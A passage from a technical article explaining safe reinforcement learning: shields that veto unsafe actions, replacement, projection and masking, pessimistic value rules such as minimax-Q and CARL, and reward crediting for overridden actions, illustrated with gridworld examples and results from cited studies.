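U1   U2   U3
L1   L2   L3   ...   goal
```

The agent's Q-values depend only on its own cell:

| Move | Q-value in L1 | Q-value in U1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 62 | 56 |
| Up | 49 | 43 |
| Down | 48 | 55 |
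| Left | 47 | 42 |

An unchecked second choice can be as dangerous as the first, as the diagonal adversary in the first section showed. The same problem arises here when the agent is in L1 and the adversary is in U2, because the adversary can enter either L2 or U1. If the agent checks its actions in order of value, it moves down instead, which is worth 48, only 1 less than moving up.

The check keeps the agent safe, but it doesn't ensure progress. Suppose the agent is in L1 and the adversary is in L3. The shield vetoes "right" because the adversary could enter L2, and the agent moves up to U1, which is safe. If the adversary then moves up to U3, the shield vetoes "right" again. The second-best action in U1 is "down", so the agent returns to L1. An adversary that keeps following the agent between the two rows can keep it moving between L1 and U1 until time runs out. The agent then never reaches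 the goal, even though it always takes the highest-valued safe action.

Masking would lead to the same loop, since the agent would pick the same moves from the list of permitted actions.

The agent's ranking doesn't have to include every action. If all the ranked actions are unsafe, Alshiekh and colleagues' shield executes another safe action, which the designer can choose arbitrarily in advance. On a 15 by 9 board with an opponent that circles the center, they compared agents that submitted one action per step with agents that submitted three. The only agent to find the shortest route submitted three and wasn't penalized for vetoed actions. Better replacements may be only part of the reason, because a longer ranking also lets the agent update more of its Q-values at once.

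Alshiekh and colleagues add that when the ranking contains no safe action, the shield may choose at random, but the probabilities must stay the same over time. Otherwise the agent would be learning in an environment whose behavior keeps changing, and the usual proofs that it will find the best policy would not apply.

### Random moves need a veto too

The second-best rule of Nouwou Mindom and colleagues applies only when the agent picks its highest-valued action. Under epsilon-greedy exploration, the agent also makes random moves, which the rule doesn't check. If the agent explores on 10% of steps and one of its four moves is dangerous, exploration leads it to make the dangerous move on 2.5% of steps. Over 20 steps in such positions, it has about a 40% chance of doing so at least once.

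In *Don't do it*, Nikonova, Xue and Renz (2022) tested a rule-based override that also applies to the agent's random moves. The designer writes short rules about the positions of nearby objects. In Freeway, a video game about crossing a busy road, one rule forbids moving up when a car is close and directly above the agent. If an action breaks a rule, the override replaces it with a random action that breaks none.

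One version of the override applies the rules only to random moves. It does not check moves the agent chooses for their estimated value, and in an unfamiliar state the agent may give a dangerous action the highest value. The other version applies the rules to every move. Nikonova and colleagues compared both versions with an ordinary deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates Q-values with a neural network, in four Atari games and a simpler road-crossing game called Crossroad. The table shows the highest reward each agent achieved in 25,000 training episodes.

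| Game | No rules | Rules for random moves | Rules for all moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossroad | −0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Freeway | 27.3 | 28.9 | 30.5 |
| Frostbite | 358 | 490 | 470 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,780 | 3,558 | 3,820 |
| Space Invaders | 1,155 | 1,470 | 1,670 |

Both versions reduced deaths or collisions in all five games and achieved higher maximum rewards than the agent without rules. However, Nikonova and colleagues chose the games because an agent has to avoid danger to score well in them. This suited the method, since caution and task success mostly went together. The maximum reward is also a poor measure of how an agent usually performed.

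Like any one-step check, the rules missed dangers further ahead, so they didn't prevent every death and helped less in games such as Ms. Pac-Man.

Nikonova and colleagues also tried learning the rules, which take time to write by hand. In Crossroad, they trained a simple classifier to label states as safe or unsafe and used a model to predict the state each action would lead to. An agent with the learned rule improved about as fast as agents with handwritten rules.

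### Random, default and backup actions

Choosing a safe action at random makes the agent try all the safe options equally often, which helps it explore. It would also eventually break the loop between L1 and U1. But the choice doesn't depend on the goal, so an agent that often triggers the veto may wander.

A fixed default, such as standing still, requires almost no computation, but it isn't always safe. If the adversary is in L2, an agent that stands still in L1 can be hit on the next move. A hovering drone can usually wait safely, but a car that stops on a highway may cause a crash. Even when the default is safe, the agent may wait forever if the danger never passes.

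A backup policy can plan several steps ahead, for example by braking and then steering to the side of the road. According to Krasowski and colleagues, it is the only practical replacement when there isn't enough time to work out the full set of safe actions. They also describe an argument from earlier work that replacing an unsafe action with the one that takes the system furthest from danger may work better than projection in the real world, where the model is uncertain, because it leaves more room for error.

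### Nearest actions and masks

Steering angles and motor speeds vary continuously, so a designer can measure how far apart two actions are. Projection uses this to change the agent's action as little as possible:

$$\tilde{a} = \arg\min_{\hat{a}}\ \text{dist}(a,\hat{a}) \quad \text{subject to } \hat{a} \text{ being safe in state } s$$

Here $a$ is the proposed action and $\tilde{a}$ is the one the shield executes. Suppose a car can steer up to 30 degrees either way, but an obstacle makes any right turn of more than 12 degrees unsafe. Projection reduces a proposed right turn of 20 degrees to 12 and leaves one of 10 degrees unchanged. Projection usually makes no sense on a gridworld, where "up" is no more similar to "left" than to "right".

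The computation is manageable if the safety limits are simple. One common method uses a *control barrier function*, which measures how far the system is from danger and limits how quickly that margin may shrink. Another, *model predictive control*, searches for a short plan that ends in a region where a known controller can keep the system safe. If it finds no such plan, the system continues with the previous one. Krasowski and colleagues note that both methods are difficult to apply around moving obstacles, so neither is easy to use against an adversary.

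Projection also tends to keep the system close to danger, because the nearest safe action lies on the boundary of the safe set. In the experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, this often left the agent with few safe actions on the next step, and with hardly any after several unsafe proposals in a row. Rounding errors could also make the optimization problem unsolvable, so projection needed its own fallback.

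Masking avoids the optimization problem. With discrete actions, the shield sets the probability of each unsafe action to zero and rescales the rest. If an agent would go right 60% of the time, up 20%, and down and left 10% each, masking "right" raises up to 50% and down and left to 25% each. The shield has to check every action, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of actions.

Continuous actions are harder to mask because there are infinitely many. Krasowski and colleagues propose compressing the full range of actions into the safe range, using a formula that requires both ranges to have the same center. The car in the example can safely steer anywhere from 30 degrees left to 12 degrees right, but the mask has to limit it to 12 degrees either way, which rules out safe left turns of more than 12 degrees. The mask also shrinks every proposed angle to 40% of its size, even if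 the proposal was already safe. A right turn of 20 degrees becomes 8, and a safe one of 10 degrees becomes 4.

### A benchmark of replacement, projection and masking

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three approaches on two control tasks. In one, the agent had to balance a pendulum upright. In the other, it had to hold a simulated quadrotor drone at a fixed point despite random disturbances. The drone could move only in a vertical plane. All the shields used the same set of safe states, so they differed only in how they changed the agent's actions.

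The comparison covered five learning algorithms and ten training runs for each setting. TD3, SAC and one version of PPO used continuous actions, while DQN and another version of PPO used discrete actions.

No shielded agent broke the safety rule. The differences in return were clearer on the quadrotor. The table gives average quadrotor scores after training for three of the algorithms, and scores closer to zero are better. The agents received no penalty for vetoed actions.

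| Algorithm | No shield | Random safe action | Backup controller | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | −0.90 | −0.19 | −0.26 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| PPO, continuous | −0.86 | −0.39 | −0.27 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| PPO, discrete | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.34 | −0.25 |

The unshielded agents with continuous actions failed at the task, with violation rates of about 95%. Every kind of shield improved both their safety and their return. The unshielded PPO agent with discrete actions had no violations after training and scored better than all the shielded versions, though the version with random replacement came close.

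Random replacement earned the highest return of the three approaches, averaged over all five algorithms. It also intervened less often than projection. With SAC, projection changed 52% of the trained agent's actions, while random replacement changed only 5%. This is probably because projection keeps the system near the boundary, where the agent's next proposed action is often unsafe too.

The best choice still depended on the algorithm. Masking did best with TD3 and the backup controller did best with continuous PPO, but many of the differences were no larger than the variation between runs. Krasowski and colleagues recommend replacement as the simplest method that performed well, and masking when the actions are discrete. They advise against projection unless the designer already has a suitable controller to build on.

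The narrower comparisons they cite don't all match the benchmark's results. In a study of energy management, a backup controller outperformed random safe actions. In a car-following task, masking learned slightly faster than projection. In another driving study, the masked agent reached the goal less often than the agent using projection, but had only three actions to choose from.

The benchmark provides little evidence about how well an agent can get past an adversary. Both tasks reward the agent for staying near one safe point, so the cautious actions are mostly also the successful ones. The benchmark also didn't include second-best selection.

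### Getting out of a loop

A later paper, *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2024), measured how often a safe agent fails to reach its target. A simulated robot had to reach a target among obstacles without a map, using lidar, a laser sensor, to measure distances. At first, the robot's shield applied only collision rules, which forbade turning when an obstacle was too close and limited each move to the free distance ahead.

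They then added a rule against loops. The shield records the robot's recent positions and actions, and blocks the robot from repeating an action in the same place within a set number of steps. Positions and actions vary continuously, so the rule groups them into cells and treats everything in a cell as the same. On the board with L1 and U1, this rule would block "up" the second time the agent was in L1, and the agent would have to try "down" or "left".

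In a final version, the shield also chose the safe action whose turning speed was closest to the one the robot proposed. Kim and colleagues tested fully trained agents, partly trained agents and an agent that drove without lidar data. Each table cell gives the task success rate and then the collision rate, over 500 runs.

| Agent | No shield | Collision rules | With loop rule | With nearest action |
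|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 87% / 3% | 87% / 0% | 90% / 0% | 92% / 0% |
| Partly trained | 77% / 1% | 76% / 0% | 79% / 0% | 80% / 0% |
| Blind | 22% / 78% | 40% / 0% | 47% / 1% | 69% / 1% |

For the fully trained agent, the collision rules removed every collision without raising the success rate. Runs that would have ended in a crash ended in a timeout instead, with the robot moving back and forth in front of an obstacle. This effect was clearer for the blind agent. The rules prevented collisions in 78% of runs, but success rose by only 18 percentage points, and 60% of runs timed out.

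The loop rule recovered a few percentage points of success rate for each agent. Choosing the nearest safe action then raised the blind agent's success rate by another 22 points but made little difference to the others, which rarely needed correcting.

The nearest safe action did much better here than in the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues. One reason may be that Kim and colleagues added the shield after training. A small correction preserves most of a trained agent's behavior, whereas an agent that trains with projection spends much of its time at the edge of the safe region. The loop rule may also have kept the robot from getting stuck at that edge.

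Kim and colleagues also tested four agents that had to cross to opposite sides of an open area while keeping a minimum distance from one another. The agents had learned nothing about this requirement. The shield reduced violations from 35–49% of runs to zero and raised the success rate from 53–66% to 93–97%. In this test, preventing collisions was nearly enough for the agents to reach their targets.

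### When no action is safe

Every replacement rule must specify what to do in a state where all actions break the rules. In such a state, the override by Nikonova and colleagues picks an action at random, even if one action would almost certainly cause a collision and another carries only a slight risk. Pranger and Könighofer's method instead falls back to the least risky actions.

Kim and colleagues try to rule out such states before the agent starts. They call a set of rules *realizable* if, for every possible observation and every history the shield might have stored, at least one action satisfies all the rules. A *proper shield* always has a safe action available. The shields that Alshiekh and colleagues build from a winning region have this property on finite boards, and Kim and colleagues extend it to continuous positions and actions.

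Their software checks the rules before deployment. It treats the observation and the shield's memory as moves by an opponent, and the action as the reply. If some combination of observation and memory leaves no valid action, the designer has to change the rules.

The loop rule is one reason this check is useful. A robot among fixed obstacles can normally satisfy the collision rules by standing still, but the loop rule forbids it from staying still. Kim and colleagues ran the shield without the check and counted how many of 500 test episodes included a point where the shield found no permitted action.

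| Steps remembered | 3 action cells | 5 action cells | 30 action cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 288 | 6 | 0 |
| 100 | 336 | 30 | 0 |

A longer memory forbids more actions, and with coarser cells each forbidden action covers more of the range. With a 100-step memory and 30 cells, no test episode failed, but the check showed that the robot could run out of permitted actions, presumably because a robot that stays in one place long enough can use up all 30 cells.

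The software may never finish the check if the rules can refer to an unlimited past. Kim and colleagues avoid this by using a finite number of cells and a fixed memory, and by assuming that the current state and the agent's action fully determine the parts of the next state that matter for safety. That assumption fails when an adversary can choose its moves freely.

A proper shield can also fail if its sensors miss something. The blind agent's remaining collisions happened because obstacles fell between the lidar beams, and Kim and colleagues say more beams would prevent these collisions. They also list the time needed to compute a safe alternative as an open problem, since a robot has to act before the danger arrives.

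## Choosing cautiously by pessimistic values

An agent may not need a separate veto if its action values already account for what could go wrong. A dangerous action then ranks low, so the agent doesn't propose it. The designer doesn't need a rule for replacing vetoed actions, and the agent can weigh a slight risk against a large gain. But without a veto, nothing stops the agent from taking a dangerous action if its action values are wrong.

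### Four rules, four choices

Suppose the agent chooses one of four moves. The adversary then moves away, stays still, cuts across the agent's path or approaches, each with a probability of 25%. The table shows the agent's return in each case. A collision counts as −100 and happens only if the agent goes right and the adversary approaches. The low returns for "up" come from long detours.

| Agent's action | Adversary moves away | Stays | Cuts across | Approaches |
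|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 95 | 90 | 85 | −100 |
| Up | 80 | 60 | 12 | 8 |
| Down | 42 | 38 | 36 | 12 |
| Left | 26 | 24 | 22 | 20 |

Let $Q(a,b)$ be the return if the agent takes action $a$ and the adversary makes move $b$. Four rules score the agent's actions as follows:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Expected value:} &\quad \textstyle\sum_b p(b)\,Q(a,b)\\
\text{Worst case:} &\quad \textstyle\min_b Q(a,b)\\
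\text{Value minus risk:} &\quad \xi\,V(a) - \rho(a)\\
\text{Worst half:} &\quad \text{the average of the lowest 50\% of returns}
\end{aligned}
$$

Ordinary Q-learning uses the expected value, where $p(b)$ is the probability of the adversary's move. The worst-case rule ignores these probabilities.

Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, score an action by multiplying its value $V(a)$ by a weight $\xi$ and subtracting its probability of harm $\rho(a)$. The value leaves out the collision penalty because $\rho$ already covers harm, so "right" has a value of 67.5 and a risk of 0.25. With a weight of 0.005, its score is 0.005 × 67.5 − 0.25 = 0.09.

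The worst-half rule comes from CARL, a method that Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*.

| Agent's action | Expected value | Worst case | Value minus risk | Worst half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 42.5 | −100 | 0.09 | −7.5 |
| Up | 40 | 8 | 0.20 | 10 |
| Down | 32 | 12 | 0.16 | 24 |
| Left | 23 | 20 | 0.12 | 21 |
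| Choice | Right | Left | Up | Down |

An absolute veto on collisions would block only "right", and second-best selection would then choose "up", as the value-minus-risk rule does. The other two pessimistic rules guard against low returns of any kind, so they reject "up" as well as "right", even though "up" never leads to a collision.

If the adversary moves at random, this extra caution lowers the agent's average score by 2.5 points for going up, 10.5 for going down and 19.5 for going left, compared with going right. But if the adversary picks whichever move hurts the agent most, the agent earns 20 points by going left and 8 by going up, and it collides if it goes right.

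### Planning for the opponent's best move

Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built the worst case into Q-learning. A Markov game extends a Markov decision process to several agents that choose their own actions. Littman's algorithm, *minimax-Q*, stores a value for every combination of state, agent's action and opponent's action. After each step it makes this update:

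$$Q(s,a,b) \leftarrow Q(s,a,b) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a,b)\,]$$

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\,\min_{b}\,\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(s,a,b)$$

The only change from ordinary Q-learning is in $V$, the value of a state, which is now the best average return the agent can guarantee against any move by the opponent, rather than the highest Q-value. The agent may choose at random, taking action $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$.

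Random choices can be necessary. Suppose a wall has two gaps and the adversary guards one of them, choosing at the same moment as the agent. Getting through scores 100 and a collision scores −100. An agent that always uses the same gap can guarantee only −100, because the adversary can learn to wait there. An agent that tosses a coin averages 0 whatever the adversary does. Randomizing doesn't help in the four-move example, because if the adversary approaches, no action scores more than the 20 points for "left".

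Littman tested minimax-Q on a simple two-player version of soccer, played on a small grid, in which the best policy is random. He trained two players with minimax-Q and two with ordinary Q-learning. He then stopped their learning and trained a new challenger against each, which is a demanding test because a challenger can learn to exploit any predictable habit. Littman later wrote, in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, that the results showed minimax-Q had advantages over standard Q-learning.

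Minimax-Q makes the same assumption about the opponent as a safety game, but it gives a collision a low return instead of ruling it out. It can therefore still rank the actions when all of them are dangerous. However, because the penalty is finite, a large enough reward can outweigh a collision.

### Trading value against risk

Geibel and Wysotzki object to handling harm with a large penalty because the designer can't tell how much risk remains. They also consider it inappropriate to measure, for example, a chemical plant's output and the harm an explosion does to people on the same scale.

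Their agent therefore learns two tables, one for the value of each action and one for its risk. It learns the risk table as in ordinary Q-learning, with a signal of 1 when harm occurs and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the expected sum of these signals is the probability of harm. The agent learns both tables assuming that it will next take the action with the highest weighted score.

The designer sets a limit on the risk, and the algorithm searches for the weight $\xi$. It starts at $\xi = 0$, where only risk matters, and learns the safest policy it can. If even this policy's risk exceeds the limit, the limit is probably too strict. Otherwise, the algorithm raises the weight in small steps and keeps learning until the risk from some starting state exceeds the limit.

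Geibel and Wysotzki show that if value and risk use the same discount factor, a fixed weight of $\xi$ ranks actions the same way as a penalty of $1/\xi$ for harm. The weight of 0.005 in the four-move example corresponds to a penalty of 200. With a weight of 0.01, which corresponds to the original penalty of 100, the agent would go right again. The method differs from a fixed penalty because it estimates the remaining risk and uses that estimate to adjust the weight.

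They tested the algorithm on a 6 by 6 gridworld where the 11 cells along two edges are error states that end the episode. One goal is next to the error states and the other is in the opposite corner. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching either goal and nothing otherwise. Each move has a 21% chance of going in one of the other three directions. The limit on risk was 13% from every starting cell.

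| Weight on value | Cells above the risk limit (of 25) | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.442 |
| 0.64 (chosen by the algorithm) | 0 | Not reported |
| 4.0 | 2 | 0.460 |

With a weight of 0, the agent heads for the distant goal even from some cells near the dangerous goal. With a weight of 4, it maximizes value, and the risk exceeds 13% from two cells near the edges. The policy for 0.64 lies between these. Complete caution reduced the average value by only about 4%, probably because the agent can reach a safe goal and most cells are far from the edges.

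The method is a heuristic. In this gridworld, Geibel and Wysotzki discounted value but not risk, so they could not guarantee that learning would converge, although it did. The agent also has to enter error states to learn where they are, so the limit on risk applies to the final policy, not to training.

### Caution in an unfamiliar environment

In CARL, the agent does the dangerous part of its learning in many practice environments where accidents do no damage, such as simulations of cars that handle differently. There it trains a group of neural networks to predict what each action will lead to. When the agent enters a new environment, it doesn't know which dynamics apply, so its predictions vary.

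To choose an action, the agent considers many possible sequences of actions and simulates each one repeatedly. If $r_1, \dots, r_N$ are the predicted returns for sequence $A$, the score is

$$R_c(A) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\; r_i \le v} r_i$$

where $c$ is a caution setting from 0 to 100 and $v$ is the cutoff below which the worst $100 - c$ percent of the predictions lie. At 0 the score is the ordinary average. Zhang and colleagues used 50, which keeps the worst half. The formula divides by the number of all predictions, not only the worst ones, but this doesn't affect the ranking. The agent executes the first action of the best sequence and then plans again.

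In the new environment, the agent keeps training the networks on what it observes. As their predictions converge, the worst half moves closer to the average, so the agent becomes less cautious without anyone changing the setting. The caution that comes from taking the minimum over an opponent's moves doesn't fade in this way, because more data can't rule out a legal move.

A low return is not always a good proxy for harm. A car may save time by driving over a curb, and a rule based on returns would allow it. Zhang and colleagues therefore offer a second version, which takes the average return and subtracts the predicted probability of catastrophe multiplied by a weight. It resembles the value-minus-risk rule and requires someone to label catastrophic states during the practice phase.

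Researchers tested CARL on driving a wider car, balancing a longer pole, running with a disabled joint and handling larger balls. After a few episodes of adaptation, it earned higher rewards with fewer failures than the comparison methods. In the pole task, the practice poles were between 0.4 and 0.8 units long and the test poles were up to 2.5. CARL does not guarantee safety, because if none of the networks predicts a danger, the worst half of their predictions won't include it.

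### When the observation is false

A shield that reads the same corrupted observation as the agent gives no protection. Suppose the adversary is two cells to the agent's right, so it could step into the cell between them. An attacker alters the sensor reading to show the adversary three cells away. The shield correctly calculates that an adversary at that distance can't reach the cell, so it permits "right", but its guarantee holds only for the reported position.

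If the designer knows how large the error can be, the agent can consider every position that fits the reading. Lütjens, Everett and How (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use this idea to choose actions:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_a\ \min_{s \,\in\, B(\hat{s},\,\epsilon)} Q(s,a)$$

Here $\hat{s}$ is the observed state and $B(\hat{s},\epsilon)$ contains all states within a distance $\epsilon$ of it. In the example, suppose the error is at most one cell, so the adversary is two, three or four cells away. Suppose also that "right" is worth −100 if the adversary is two cells away and 62 otherwise, while "down" is always worth 54. The agent goes down because the lowest value of "down", 54, is higher than the lowest value of "right", −100.

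On a small board, the agent can check every position. A robot's observations vary continuously and its action values come from a neural network, so Lütjens and colleagues compute a lower bound on each action's value. They replace each input with a range, such as an obstacle's position plus or minus 10 centimeters, and work out the range of possible outputs layer by layer. Many units in the network output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. When a unit's input range includes both signs, the method bounds its output between two straight lines. The final lower bound may be lower than the true minimum but never higher. Computing the exact minimum would take too long for a moving robot, whereas this method needed about 20 milliseconds per decision.

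The bound applies to the network's estimate of an action's value. It doesn't guarantee that the action will avoid collisions, because the network may have learned the wrong value.

Lütjens and colleagues tested the rule on an agent that crosses paths with another agent while noise or an attack shifts the other agent's reported position. Collisions decreased as $\epsilon$ increased. Up to about 0.1, reward also increased, and without noise or an attack the added caution reduced reward only slightly. Above 0.1, reward dropped sharply because the agent ran away from the other agent and never reached its goal. The researchers attribute this mainly to the larger range including states unlike any in training, for which the network's values were unreliable. They add that even an agent with perfect values could run away or freeze if every action might lead to a collision.

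In a pole-balancing task, noise reduced the ordinary agent's reward from 199 to 141. The cautious rule raised it to 180, recovering about two thirds of the loss.

An agent can also plan a route on which attacks can't hurt it. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this on a 10 by 10 board with lava. The agent has 20 steps, earns 1 point for every step at the goal and loses 20 points each time it enters lava. The attacker can interfere in only two areas of the board.

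| Attack | Ordinary best policy | Policy that plans for attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| Alters what the agent sees | −100 | 3 |
| Moves the agent to another cell | 0 | 3 |
| Alters the agent's actions | −160 | 3 |

The robust policy passes between the two areas, and its route is no longer than the original one. The agent gives up nothing by being cautious here, but only because such a route exists and the agent knows where attacks can happen. McMahan and colleagues also prove that computing even a nearly optimal defense is NP-hard if the attacker can alter observations, so no known method is fast on all large problems. If the agent always sees the true state, they can compute an optimal defense efficiently for many kinds of attack.

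### Modeling the opponent

A worst-case rule is too pessimistic if the opponent isn't trying to do harm or isn't good at it. Gallego, Naveiro and Rios Insua (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning under Threats*, propose learning how the opponent behaves. In their *threatened Markov decision process*, the agent has a belief $p(b \mid s)$ about the opponent's next move in each state. The update resembles minimax-Q but uses an average over this belief in place of the minimum:

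$$Q(s,a,b) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a,b) + \alpha\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} \sum_{b'} p(b' \mid s')\,Q(s',a',b')\Big]$$

The agent can form its belief about the opponent's next move by counting the opponent's past moves. Gallego and colleagues call such an agent a level-1 thinker, because it assumes that the opponent has no strategy. A level-2 thinker assumes that the opponent is a level-1 thinker that learns from the agent's moves. It keeps a second table of the opponent's estimated action values to predict the opponent's reply. A level-3 thinker assumes a level-2 opponent, and so on.

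They tested these agents on *friend or foe*, a gridworld in which the agent chooses between two boxes. In their version, a foe keeps a running estimate of how likely the agent is to choose each box, giving recent choices more weight, and puts the reward in the less likely one. The correct box is worth 50 and the wrong one −50.

An ordinary Q-learner lost points because its habits made it predictable. A level-1 agent that gradually forgot old observations, so that only about the last five moves mattered, averaged around 0. The level-2 agent earned a positive reward. The same was true when the agent had to walk to the boxes and lost 1 point per step. The level-2 agent modelled the foe as a level-1 Q-learner, which was inexact but good enough to beat it.

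In some episodes of the original gridworld, a friend replaces the foe and puts the reward in the box that the agent seems most likely to choose. The table shows the long-run reward per choice for three simple strategies against different opponents, including two that Gallego and colleagues did not test.

| Agent's strategy | Friend | Foe that studies past choices | Foe that also predicts the agent's strategy |
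|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always choose the same box | 50 | −50 | −50 |
| Choose the box that seems less likely | −50 | 50 | −50 |

Minimax-Q would choose at random, the only strategy here that never loses on average. It also gives up 50 points per choice against both the friend and the simple foe. An agent with a correct model of its opponent wins those points but becomes predictable, which a foe that reasons one level further can exploit. Gallego and colleagues saw something similar in a repeated game of Chicken, where an adaptive opponent exploited a level-1 agent but lost to a level-2 agent.

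In the four-move example, the best move depends heavily on the agent's model of the adversary. If the agent knows that the adversary never approaches and that the adversary's other moves are equally likely, "right" is worth 90 on average and "left" only 24. Choosing "left" under the worst-case rule then loses 66 points on average to avoid a collision that can't happen. But "right" is better than "up" only if the probability of an approach is below about 27%. If the true probability is 25%, a small error in the estimate can change the choice.

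### Learning when to use an emergency controller

*Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) combines worst-case values with a separate safety mechanism. A *regular controller* pursues the task and an *emergency controller* tries to keep the system in safe states. Each chooses an action at every step, and the two actions together determine what happens next.

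The emergency controller maximizes the long-run rate of survival, assuming that the regular controller always takes the most dangerous action:

$$\max_{\text{emergency}}\ \min_{\text{regular}}\ \lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{1}{n}\log P(\text{safe for } n \text{ steps})$$

If the system stays safe with 99% probability at each step, the rate is log 0.99, or about −0.01. The highest possible rate is 0, which the controller reaches if it can keep the system safe forever. The formula has the same structure as minimax-Q, but the opponent is the agent's own regular controller, so the emergency controller doesn't rely on the rest of the agent to behave sensibly.

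Both controllers learn from experience. The regular controller learns more slowly, so it can treat the emergency controller's behavior as nearly fixed. It minimizes the average cost of the task, giving more weight to transitions from which the system is likely to remain safe.

In the first test, an agent had to cross a 5 by 5 board with three hazardous cells between the start and the goal. The emergency controller chose between two modes. In Normal mode, the agent moved in the intended direction 70% of the time and could enter a hazard. In Shield mode, it moved in the intended direction only 60% of the time, but it stayed in place if a move would have taken it into a hazard. If the regular controller heads straight for a neighboring hazard, the agent has a 30% chance of staying safe in Normal mode and a 100% chance in Shield mode, so the worst-case rule selects Shield. The second test used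 the same two modes in a simplified car simulation with 169 safe states.

Lin and colleagues compared their method, coupled control, with RCRL and RESPO, two algorithms that balance reward against safety in a single objective. They trained each method with the same 100 random seeds, for 150,000 steps on the board and 300,000 in the car task. They then calculated the probabilities of reaching the goal and of entering an unsafe state within 60 decisions. In both tasks, coupled control had a substantial probability of reaching the goal and exactly zero probability of entering an unsafe state. RCRL and RESPO were less likely to reach the goal and had a high probability of entering an unsafe state.

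The record of zero violations is less impressive than it looks, because Shield mode makes violations impossible by design. The emergency controller only had to learn to select this mode near hazards. The other two algorithms had the same modes available and still failed to avoid the hazards, so the comparison shows an advantage in learning when to use a safety mechanism, but it doesn't show that the method could build one.

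The theoretical guarantee covers the policy that learning eventually converges to, not exploration or a policy after limited training. It also doesn't strictly apply to the car task, which violates one of its assumptions. The hazards in both tests were stationary, so the results give little evidence of how the method would perform against a moving adversary.

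## Training a learner whose actions are overridden

When a post-shield overrides a learning agent, the record of that step contains two actions, the one the agent proposed (say, "right") and the one the shield executed (say, "down"). The designer has to decide which entries in the agent's table the resulting reward should change. This choice affects how well the agent learns its task and whether it would still act safely without the shield.

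### One update under three rules

In the example from the first section, "right" has a Q-value of 62 and "down" has 54, but the adversary could enter the cell on the right, so the shield vetoes "right" and executes "down". Suppose the step reward is −1 and the highest Q-value in the new state is 60, with a learning rate of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9 as before. The new estimate for "down" is −1 + 0.9 × 60 = 53, so its Q-value falls from 54 to 53.5.

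How the agent updates the entry for "right" depends on the rule. It can leave the entry unchanged and update only the executed action. It can give "right" the reward that followed, using the same fresh estimate of 53. Or it can replace the step reward with a penalty for proposing "right". With a penalty of −20, the fresh estimate is −20 + 54 = 34.

| Rule | "Right" after one update | "Right" after many | "Down" after many | What the agent ends up proposing |
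|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit the executed action only | 62 | 62 | 53 | Right |
| Give the proposal the reward | 57.5 | 53 | 53 | Either |
| Punish the proposal | 48 | 34 | 53 | Down |

If the designer removes the shield after training, an agent that credited rewards only to executed actions will immediately move "right". An agent that credited rewards to the actions it proposed has no reason to prefer "down", because the shield always replaced "right" with "down" during training, so both earned the same reward. Only the agent that was punished for proposing "right" has learned to avoid it.

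Alshiekh and colleagues discuss both rewarding and punishing the agent's overridden proposal, and conclude that the shield has to stay on in either case. Punishment teaches the agent that an action is unsafe without the agent carrying it out, but it doesn't guarantee that the final policy contains no unsafe actions. For example, a tabular agent learns nothing about positions in which it never proposed the dangerous move.

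A pre-shield has the same effect as crediting only executed actions. The agent can't pick a forbidden action, so that action's table entry keeps its starting value. If the table starts at zero and the permitted moves are worth about 50, the forbidden move ranks last and the agent appears to have learned caution. But with the rewards used here, a position 24 or more steps from the goal is worth less than zero even with perfect play. The forbidden move, still at zero, then ranks first, and the agent would take it as soon as the shield was removed.

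### Shielded learners on two boards

Alshiekh and colleagues tested these rules on two gridworlds. In both, a robot had to visit colored regions in a fixed order. It received a reward for completing the tour and a penalty for breaking a safety rule, and it learned with tabular Q-learning and epsilon-greedy exploration.

On the 9 by 9 board with bombs, the shielded robot ranked three actions at each step and received a penalty for each one the shield corrected. Both this robot and an unshielded one reached the top score, but the shielded robot tended to learn faster and never broke a rule.

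On the 15 by 9 board with the circling opponent, only the robot that ranked three actions and received no punishment found the shortest route. The shielded robots that ranked a single action or received punishments settled on longer ones. A longer ranking may help partly because it gives the agent more updates. If the shield rejects the only action proposed, the agent updates two entries, one for the proposal and one for the executed action. If the shield rejects all three ranked actions, the agent updates four. Alshiekh and colleagues don't explain why punishment led to a longer route.

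Other tests also suggest that a shielded agent need not be punished when its actions are overridden. A simulated car driving around a block learned faster with a shield and no punishment than without a shield, and it never crashed. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In the water tank example, Q-learning and a related algorithm, Sarsa, both found the best policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one.

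If the agent attributes each outcome to the action it proposed, even when the shield overrode that action, the designer can treat the shield as part of the environment. For example, if the shield replaces "right" with "down", proposing "right" moves the agent down. Alshiekh and colleagues show that the shield and the environment together form an ordinary Markov decision process, so any algorithm that converges on such processes also converges with the shield in place, provided that the agent can observe the shield's state.

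*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained with a post-shield, often called a "safety filter" in robotics, converges to the best of all safe policies, even though its training takes no account of safety. The proof assumes that the filter prevents every violation and restricts the agent as little as possible.

This result assumes that the filter stays on. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains robots for a touchdown game, calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment. During training, the robots experience the consequences of each override and learn tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides.

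### A decision process with overrides

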